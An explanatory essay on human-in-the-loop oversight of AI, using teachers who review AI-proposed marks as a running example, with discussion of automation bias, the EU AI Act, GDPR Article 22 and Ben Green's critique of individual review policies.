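# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI, and teachers and other practitioners as its overseers

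## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect. Schools, hospitals and public agencies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often promise to keep a human in the loop as a safeguard against the system's errors. The person who checks the output is the overseer. Each check of a single output is a review, and a decision to replace or reject the output is an override.

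In a simple case, an AI system reads a student's short science answers and proposes 5 marks out of 10, and a teacher must confirm or change that mark before the student sees it. This arrangement has a "human in the loop" whether the teacher reads every answer or none of them, so the phrase needs to be clarified before anyone can ask whether the arrangement works.

### Where the phrase comes from

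*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

The loop in aviation is a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller works out a response, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures again. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a technical memorandum for NASA, asked how far, if at all, designers should include the pilot in that loop. They described a flight as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a device called a yaw damper corrects oscillations too fast for any pilot to correct. The loops further out are steering, which the pilot or the autopilot can do, and then navigation. The outermost loop covers rare decisions, such as diverting to another airport, which they expected to stay with the pilot. They also asked whether an automatic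 system should make a change and inform the operator, or wait for the operator to acknowledge it first. A school has the same choice with the proposed 5.

For weapons, keeping a human in the loop is about permission to use force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report against autonomous weapons, applied "in the loop" to robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. American usage is a little looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts a "fire and forget" missile as a human-in-the-loop weapon because an operator chose the target, even though the missile does the rest. US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, as War on the Rocks pointed out, never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

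In the machine-learning sense, by contrast, the human supplies labels from which a model learns. In active learning, the system repeatedly asks a person to label the examples about which it is most uncertain. Suppose that, before the school bought its grading system, the developer paid other teachers to mark several thousand sample answers and trained the model on their marks. Those teachers may have improved the model, but they can't stop this 5 from reaching the student. Only the first two lineages concern oversight, because a pilot or a weapons operator can affect the action at hand. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether it refers to training or to decision-making, since learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

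The senses overlap in practice. If the teacher changes the student's mark from a 5 to a 7, that is oversight. The vendor may later use the correction as training data for the next version of the model, but that contribution is not oversight.

Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a real control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back, whereas a mark goes out to the student and normally nothing returns. They also note that "keep me in the loop" ordinarily means sharing information with someone who will not normally need to act. A school could use the phrase in that sense to describe a teacher who only receives a copy of the marks. They call such flattering uses "humanwashing", after greenwashing. The complaint is fair, but the phrase is now hard to avoid, and a definition that doesn't require a literal loop removes much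 of the problem.

### In, on and over the loop

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

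The difference between the two is easiest to see when the teacher falls ill. With the teacher in the loop, the 5 stays in draft and the student waits. With the teacher on the loop, the system posts its marks at six o'clock on Friday unless someone steps in, so the student gets the 5. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as a difference in degree. They seem right about the grading example, because the teacher's silence blocks the mark in the first arrangement and releases it in the second.

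"Human over the loop" is a looser term for people who control the system as a whole but not its individual outputs. In the school, this might be the head of science, who decides that the AI may mark short answers but not essays, and who compares fifty of its marks each month with marks from experienced teachers. Baum and Laux call setting limits beforehand "anticipatory" control and reviewing the record afterwards "asynchronous" control. Neither helps a student who received a wrong 5 this week, though the monthly comparison may help next month's students. But if the head checks a batch before the marks go out, the head can still stop a wrong one. The classification depends on whether a correction can arrive before the output takes effect, not on the length of the delay.

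*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop further, to requirements, design, deployment and governance. At that level, an organisation or public body exercises control through approval, testing and audit. This is institutional oversight, which is a different activity from review.

The right arrangement for a task depends partly on how quickly decisions must be made. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people cannot decide fast enough or need not approve everything. Marks can wait a day, so speed alone gives a school no reason to take the teacher out of the loop, though the volume of marking or growing confidence in the system might. Almost all the practitioners interviewed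 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building up confidence and then gradually releasing the human.

A human on the loop can end up supervising in name only. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited to count. It quoted the robotics writer Peter W. Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, whose operator has about half a second to override it. A teacher who has ten minutes to review 150 new marks and object to any of them is not much better able to supervise.

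### Monitoring, intervening and the Dagstuhl definition

Oversight consists of monitoring, which means observing what the system does and judging whether something is wrong, and intervening, which means doing something about it. Either can fail without the other, as accidents and incidents collected by Wiener and Curry show. Monitoring failed in December 1972, when the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. An altitude chime sounded, but they flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Intervention came late in another incident, in which the autopilot pitched an aircraft sharply down 500 feet above the ground. The pilot was fully aware of it but did not react until the position was critical.

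Both activities appear in the working definition from a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

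The word "deliberate" in the definition rules out a teacher who happens to glance at the marks, because somebody has to assign the job and prepare a person for it. "Specific task" means that good oversight of short science answers is little evidence of good oversight of essays. Because the definition counts severity as well as likelihood, a review that catches a mark that would have wrongly failed a student may matter more than one that corrects several 6s to 7s. The paper also allows the work to be spread over several people and levels, so the teacher need not do everything alone.

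They list preconditions for monitoring and for intervening. To monitor, the teacher needs the relevant information, including at least the student's answers and the mark scheme. She also has to notice the telling details and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the time she has.

Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways:

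- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The AI cannot read the student's handwriting and returns the paper unmarked, and the teacher marks it. She needs to know enough about the class and the test to pick up the task, but she does not have to find the problem.
- **Error detection.** The person identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The AI proposes 5 with no sign of difficulty, the answers deserve 7, and the teacher has to discover this herself.
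- **Synergy.** The person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

An overseer can catch most of an AI's errors without achieving synergy, because she may also overturn correct decisions. Suppose the AI marks 100 papers and gets 10 wrong. The teacher corrects 6 of the 10, a catch rate of 60%, but also changes 9 of the 90 correct marks to wrong ones, a false override rate of 10%. After her review, 13 papers have wrong marks, up from 10.

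In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the share of wrong marks after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review improves on the AI only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. As the AI becomes more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct marks that the teacher could wrongly change, so at a given catch rate her false override rate must be lower for review to help. Synergy also requires the final marks to be more accurate than the teacher's own. If she would have made 8 mistakes marking alone, a reviewed total of 9 improves on the AI's 10 but is not synergy.

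### Errors in relying on AI

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a student continues an answer on the back of the page, the AI misses it and raises no flag, and the teacher doesn't turn the page over. In an error of commission, the person acts on bad advice. For example, the AI deducts marks for an unusual but valid method, and the teacher confirms the reduced mark even though the correct working is in front of her.

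Aviation has rough counterparts to both. The Miami crew relied on an autopilot that was no longer holding altitude, though distraction played a large part and an alert did sound. Wiener and Curry also described a take-off from Denver in which the pilots braked because of a false stall warning, despite normal airspeed and pitch readings, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The pilots had a split second to decide, less time than a teacher usually has with a paper, and Wiener and Curry thought they probably had little choice but to believe the alarm.

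Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A teacher who once saw the AI misread a diagram may then re-mark everything by instinct, even though the AI's marks agree with the examiners' more often than hers do. She may have both a high catch rate and a high false override rate.

Anchoring draws a person's judgement towards a number or judgement they saw first. Unaided, the teacher would have given the answers 8. She sees the AI's 5, decides it is too harsh, and settles on 6. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring is harder to spot than automation bias because the teacher has changed the AI's mark. The school's records show an override, and she may well regard the 6 as her independent view.

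Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. If the AI gives a student's answers a 5, for example, the teacher confirms the mark if they are worth 5 and changes it if they are worth 7. The number of overrides alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a teacher relies on the AI appropriately. A teacher who changes nothing all term may be inattentive, or the AI may have been right every time. Finding out which requires someone who knows the correct marks.

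### Hard cases

A teacher who opens a list of thirty proposed marks and clicks "approve all" without reading anything is in the loop. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine, because the marks cannot go out without it. But she monitors nothing, so under the Dagstuhl definition she provides no oversight. A colleague who read all thirty papers, agreed with every mark and then clicked the same button would have overseen the system properly. Their records would be identical unless the software logged what each had opened.

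Baum and Laux, who both also worked on the Dagstuhl framework, draw a stronger conclusion from cases like this: in their view, oversight always belongs on the loop. They treat a person whose confirmation the process requires as part of that process, and overseeing it as a separate role, even when the same person holds both. In ordinary usage, the teacher who must confirm the mark is the overseer. The distinction is useful in practice because a school that separates the two roles has to ask whether it has given the teacher time for oversight. Gaube and colleagues also treat user and overseer as roles that one person can fill.

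The second teacher reads every paper carefully but is not allowed to change the mark. However well she monitors, she provides oversight only if she can act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions, so if she can send the paper to a head of department who has the power to correct the mark, the two of them oversee the system together. If she can only confirm the mark, she has responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which in Gaube and colleagues' view creates an illusion of control.

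A third teacher has full authority to change marks but never sees the student's work, only a name, the proposed 5 and perhaps a paragraph of explanation from the AI. She could still catch a narrow set of errors, for example by spotting an impossible total or querying a sudden drop by a strong student. But she cannot judge whether the answers deserve a 5. The AI's explanation cannot replace the student's work, because it may repeat any misreading that produced the mark.

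The last teacher marks the paper first, records an 8, and only then sees the AI's 5. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording one's own view first to protect against anchoring, and this teacher, unlike the others, forms her first judgement independently. Wiener and Curry noted that when designers automate monitoring rather than control, the computer monitors the operator. If the 8 stands unless she reconsiders, the AI is acting as a second marker and she is the one under review. She still has to oversee the AI when she compares the two marks, because she may give up a correct 8 for a wrong 5. She also spends the full time marking the paper, which is probably what the school hoped to save.

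## The case for a professional's review of every consequential decision

Supporters of human review hold that a qualified professional should examine every decision with serious consequences for a person, and have the chance to change it, before it takes effect. In a school, such decisions include marks that count towards a final grade, places on a course and accusations of cheating. In a hospital or a public agency, they include diagnoses and refusals of benefits. Supporters accept that this review takes time.

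The U.S. Department of Education's *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), a handout summarising a longer report, recommends keeping teachers or other people in the loop wherever AI detects patterns and automates educational processes. The Department asked everyone in education to adopt "Humans-in-the-Loop" as a key criterion and wanted systems that people can inspect and override. In the full report, according to Klein's *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning* (2023), the Department hoped for a future more like an electric bike, whose rider stays aware and in control but works less hard, than like a robot vacuum, which works without human involvement or oversight.

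The comparison with a cyclist fits a teacher who plans a lesson with an AI better than one who reviews the marks it has given. A cyclist steers throughout the ride, whereas a teacher who receives thirty finished marks can only check them afterwards, like someone inspecting a floor after the vacuum has cleaned it. She may check them well, but the comparison with a cyclist gives no reason to expect that she will.

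The 2023 report's advice was not legally binding on schools. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, criticised the report. In July 2025, under a new administration, the Department asked in a letter about federal grants that educators lead the use of AI in schools. That is a looser standard, because educators can lead the use of a system without checking each output.

Four arguments support the stricter standard, and they don't all support it equally well.

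### Practitioners know things the AI does not

Suppose a student writes that she would "do the potato test", her class's name for using iodine to detect starch. An AI that has only the answer and the mark scheme withholds the mark, but her teacher, who invented the name, awards it. Klein reports a similar example from the Department, in which a voice-recognition program may underrate a child's reading because its developers never trained it on the child's regional accent. A teacher who hears the child read every week would probably judge the reading more accurately.

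A study of mathematics teachers shows them using this kind of knowledge. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, recruited seven teachers of 12- and 13-year-olds at six American schools. The teachers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite word problems from their curriculum around their students' interests. They kept prompting until they were satisfied, then gave the problems to their 521 students. They used 558 prompts to produce 143 problems, and 415 of those prompts were follow-ups to a first attempt.

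Many of the follow-ups asked ChatGPT to fix what it had written. The researchers counted 64 about whether the situation was realistic and 92 about the numbers or quantities. When ChatGPT wrote a problem in which shoppers bought curtain rods, a teacher asked for something that seventh-graders would buy. Another teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. A third, who had turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Nine follow-ups dealt with inappropriate or biased content, such as a scenario that tracked a person's weight. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (2026), Aniefuna describes an AI that proposed Minecraft, a game whose world consists of square blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter.

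The curtain-rod problem may have been mathematically correct, in which case a program that checked only the mathematics would have passed it. But some of these repairs needed only common sense, and models much stronger than GPT-4o are now available. The teachers' own knowledge was also limited. One teacher asked ChatGPT whether esports has an app. In 105 follow-ups the teachers chose a specific brand, game or celebrity themselves, and in 99 they asked ChatGPT to choose one.

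The repaired problems didn't appeal much to students either, who rated them an average of 2.46 out of 5 for interest. Students called a problem uninteresting in 243 written comments and interesting in 163. They often wanted problems to feature a particular singer or game, and a teacher can't write a separate version for everyone in the class.

A study of seven teachers can show that such repairs happen, but not how common or reliable they are. Nobody counted the faults the teachers missed, so we don't know what share they caught. No comparison group received ChatGPT's unedited problems, so we also don't know whether the repairs made the problems better for students. The teachers were paid volunteers who had attended a two-hour training session that covered bias. Two researchers watched them work and asked for their reasons, which probably made them more careful than they would have been alone.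 They were also writing practice problems with the AI, not reviewing finished decisions. Walkington and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn that putting a teacher in the loop does not guarantee that the teacher will monitor the AI.

A critic could reply that the school should give the AI the missing knowledge. The school could upload the class notes, including the potato test. Students could type in their interests, as Khan Academy's AI tutor already allows. And some of what a teacher knows about a student should not affect the mark, which is the reason for marking papers without names.

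Supporters answer that a school can supply only the facts it already expects to matter, so somebody still has to notice the case that nobody foresaw. That seems right, and better models won't remove the problem entirely, because a model cannot use a fact that nobody has recorded. The argument supports having a knowledgeable person look at unusual cases, but it supports review of every case only if nobody can tell in advance which ones are unusual.

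### Review can stop an error before it does harm

An appeal or an audit comes after the decision. By then, a student with a wrongly low mark may have moved to a lower set, or another applicant may have taken the last place on the course. An appeal also depends on the student realising that something is wrong and being willing to complain.

*I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes both the strength and the weakness of relying on complaints to correct errors. Swanson, who teaches engineering, built an AI system to mark students' designs, code and photographs of physical work. A few times the tool deducted points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot left out part of the page or the handwriting was barely visible. When the students came to him, he looked at the work and restored the points. He is pleased that they could question the grade. But a student who was shy,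 or who assumed that the tool was right, would have kept the lower grade.

This argument assumes that the reviewer would have caught the error. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. Review can even add more errors than it removes, as in the earlier example of a teacher who corrected six wrong marks but made nine right ones wrong. Supporters reply that poor reviewing is a reason to give reviewers more time, training and authority. They can add that preventing one wrongful fail may outweigh several small mistakes. The argument depends on whether better conditions make people reliable reviewers, which is a question for experiments.

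Another difficulty is the time that review takes. Swanson once returned from two days of field trips to roughly 450 ungraded assignments. Reviewing an AI draft for each one would take 15 hours at two minutes apiece. Before he had the tool, he would have marked that many assignments "credit" or "no credit", and a student who had practised something wrongly would have kept doing so. A teacher in that position may realistically have to choose between giving unreviewed AI feedback and giving none.

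The mathematics teachers ran into the same limit. They averaged about four minutes per problem, so one alternative version of a ten-problem set would take about 40 minutes. Walkington and colleagues had planned four versions of each problem and found this untenable. Aniefuna reports Walkington's view in EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* (2026) that adapting AI output has become no easier over three years, even with training.

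The usual reply is to require review only for decisions that matter. A teacher must then review a mark that counts, but can let a comment on a practice exercise go out unread. This is sensible, but the distinction is hard to maintain in a school because small marks add up. Even when a teacher reviews the final grade, thirty unreviewed homework scores can determine it.

### Someone must be able to explain the decision and answer for it

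A student who asks why she got a 5 is owed reasons from somebody who can change the mark if those reasons are bad. In Swanson's words, the answer "cannot be, 'Because the system said so.'" Swanson and a school administrator agreed that the syllabus should tell students and parents that an AI helps with the grading, and that a teacher should re-mark any contested grade by hand.

Sceptics can point out that a teacher who approved an AI's draft mark did not produce the reasons behind it, so if she explains the mark later, she may be inventing a justification. The AI could also explain the mark, perhaps at greater length and more consistently.

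Supporters care less about whether a teacher or an AI wrote the first explanation of a mark than about what happens when the student disagrees. The teacher can reread the answer with her, see that an unusual method works, and raise the mark. An AI might do some of this too, but it has no job to lose and no duty to the student, so it cannot answer for a mark as a professional can.

That reply is persuasive, but it supports a right of appeal more directly than it supports review beforehand. A teacher who had never seen the 5 could still re-mark the paper on request and explain the result. Supporters of prior review must also argue that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a decision she had no chance to stop. If the school wants the teacher to answer for the 5, it has to show her the mark first. The school could avoid this by taking responsibility for the mark, as it does when a printed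 timetable is wrong.

Swanson also noticed that his students challenge the AI much more readily than they challenge him, which matters for appeals. A student will say that the AI got something wrong and ask for full credit, but will not tell Swanson that he made a mistake. If this holds in other classrooms, students benefit from knowing that an AI drafted the mark, whether or not the teacher reviewed it.

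### A student is owed a teacher's own judgement

Swanson's tool originally sent students a grade and a comment before Swanson had seen either. A student thanked him for an encouraging comment, which had motivated the student to redo the work and resubmit it. The comment was accurate, but Swanson had neither written nor read it. He removed the feature in April 2026 and replaced it with a screen where he reviews every draft before it goes out.

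Unlike the others, this argument would hold even if the AI never made mistakes. There was no error for Swanson to catch, and nobody had complained. He thought a student should not receive a judgement presented as the teacher's if the teacher hadn't made it.

The comment was accurate and it worked, so it is fair to ask what the student lost. If the wrong lay in the student's false belief about who wrote it, a label saying "An AI wrote this comment, and your teacher has not read it" would have corrected that. If the student was owed Swanson's own judgement, a quick approval might not have provided it, because a teacher who sees the AI's draft first may be anchored by it.

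Swanson answers the last point by requiring the teacher to check the work against the rubric, the written criteria for the mark, and take responsibility for the result, rather than glance at a score and click "approve". A teacher who does this can adopt a draft and still exercise real judgement, much as a judge can adopt a clerk's draft after working through the case. To answer the first point, he would have to argue that honesty about authorship is not enough, because students also want their teacher's attention. Walkington and colleagues cite a 2025 survey report by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which students worried that handing teachers' functions to AI would distance them from their teachers.

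The claim is plausible for a long essay or a month-long project, but much weaker for a multiple-choice quiz. Machines have marked such quizzes for decades, and few people think that the students were wronged. So the argument gives teachers a reason to read some work personally, but that reason depends on what the work meant to the student, and work can matter a great deal to a student without affecting the final grade.

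### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, goes some way towards making human oversight a legal duty. Its main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include the uses listed in an annex to the Act, Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, gives four uses in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
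- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or prepare for an assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, shows how the Commission decides which systems qualify.

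| What the system does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | Yes | It affects the student's final assessment |
| Writes end-of-unit reports with grades, which the teacher uses when deciding final grades | Yes | It affects the final assessment through the teacher |
| Averages grades already awarded | No | Narrow procedural task |
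| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | No | Improves completed human work |
| Flags marks that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, for a person to investigate | No | Detects patterns in past decisions |
| Suggests questions an educator could use to assess a student's readiness for a course | No | Preparatory task |

The AI that proposes a 5 out of 10 is therefore high-risk if the test counts, even if the school calls the 5 a suggestion and the teacher has the last word. Much depends on who judges first. If the teacher marks the paper and an AI then looks for anomalies in her marking, the system can be exempt. That seems reasonable for marks, but less so for another of the Commission's examples, in which a person supervising an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI to confirm or deny it. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity,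 although a confidently worded report from the AI could easily turn a vague suspicion into an accusation.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 sets requirements for the design. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

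- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For the grading system, this means at least that the teacher can find out where it tends to go wrong and can replace the 5 with a 7. It also means that someone can halt the marking if a whole batch looks wrong.

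Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the school, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A school would not satisfy Article 26 by assigning oversight to a teacher who reads every paper but is not allowed to change the mark, because she lacks authority.

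Neither article requires a person to approve every mark. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 does bar anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no similar rule for education. A school could probably comply with a teacher on the loop if she had the knowledge, time and power to step in. The Act therefore supports reviewing every consequential decision less strongly than people often suppose.

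These duties do not yet apply to schools. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

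Some systems may never have to comply. The Act will not cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A state school that buys a grading system in 2027 would probably fall under the 2030 deadline, while a private school that buys the same product might face no deadline. When the delay was still a proposal, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and thought it would encourage companies to rush their riskiest systems to market (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

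The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the official text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Legislators reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. Until then, a school can meet its literacy duty under the Act by offering a course, even if the teachers who check the AI's marks learn little from it.

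### When human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated

An older EU law comes closer to a right to human judgement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, other legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

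Whether Article 22 applies then depends on what "solely" means. In guidelines that they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If any involvement were enough, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. The teacher who clicks "approve all" without reading anything would fail the authorities' test, even though the marks can't go out without her.

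In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would usually be unable to give one.

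After SCHUFA, having a person make the final decision is not enough to take it outside Article 22. The test is how far the outcome depends on the machine's output. The court has not applied this to AI marking, but the parallel is close where a company supplies the marks and a school adopts nearly all of them. Some marks would fall outside Article 22 anyway because they don't affect the student significantly enough. A 5 on a weekly test is unlikely to meet that threshold, but a mark that decides university entry might.

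The ruling left open how strong the dependence must be. A court would have to look at how a teacher worked, not only at how often she agreed with the AI, since a teacher who confirms 98% of the AI's marks may have read every paper or none.

Exam regulators can set stricter rules for their own field. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, stated in April 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations, citing concerns about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Unlike the AI Act, this rules out a system that issues exam marks by itself while a person watches. But "sole" raises the same difficulty as "solely", since an exam board would need to know how much of the marking a human examiner must do before the AI no longer counts as the sole marker.

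## The case that individual review gives false assurance

Under rules such as Article 22, much depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision, and little on whether that person made the decision any better. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that reviewers mostly fail to improve algorithmic decisions, and that policies requiring review do harm by hiding this. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, was writing about government agencies, among which he counts schools. His argument has four steps:

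1. Policies let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that a person oversees each one. They assume that people can do this.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do it reliably.
3. The condition therefore reassures the public without removing the danger, and it makes flawed systems look acceptable.
4. It also moves the blame for errors from the vendors and agency leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

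### What the policies require and why Green thinks it fails

Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child protection. The abstract of Green's 2021 draft gives the total as 40, but the draft's appendix and the published article both list 41.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by searching and by following up news stories and academic work, so the proportions are weak evidence about the world's laws in general. His argument depends only on such policies being common and sharing the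 assumption in step 1.

He thinks all three approaches fail. A ban on solely automated decisions rarely applies to the systems that cause the most protest, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision.

In his reading of the research, discretion is no more reliable. London police who checked live facial-recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and some studies found this widened racial disparities.

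"Meaningful" oversight usually requires a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Judges can already overrule algorithms. Explanations of an algorithm, which should help reviewers understand it, have led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to check. People who see a risk score also give risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it.

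Green borrows an explanation from Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

Green's best example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased and that relying on them might violate due process. It still allowed judges to consult them at sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court still had to decide whether the score was good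 enough.

His example of the shift of blame is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Elish calls someone who absorbs the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone".

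Individual review can give false assurance even when reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose a school films students at home during exams, and a teacher judges every cheating alert correctly. No student is falsely accused, but the school is still filming children's bedrooms. Green would add that accurate review makes the filming harder to oppose.

### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision before it does so. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone or to give them up altogether.

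In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. The report has to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", as Green believes police facial recognition and predictive policing do. No degree of accuracy could excuse a use that crosses one. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs, and whether rigorous tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. The table gives Green's answer for each combination, with a possible example from a school.

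| Need for discretion | Algorithm's trustworthiness | Who should decide | Possible school example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Mainly or only the algorithm | Marking multiple-choice answers |
| Low | Low | Mainly or only a person | Marking handwritten sums with a program that confuses 1 and 7 |
| High | High | Mainly or only a person | Marking essays with an AI that usually agrees with examiners |
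| High | Low | Only a person | Deciding whether a student cheated, with an unproven detector |

In the two middle rows, the algorithm may play a part only as far as rigorous research shows it helps. Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions in the top row worse.

If a person and an algorithm would share a decision, the agency must also produce evidence that the person can oversee the algorithm and that this oversight improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find the obvious problems, then running experiments with the practitioners who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor its staff's use of the algorithm after deployment. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and algorithms together before deployment.

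In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body has to approve it. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

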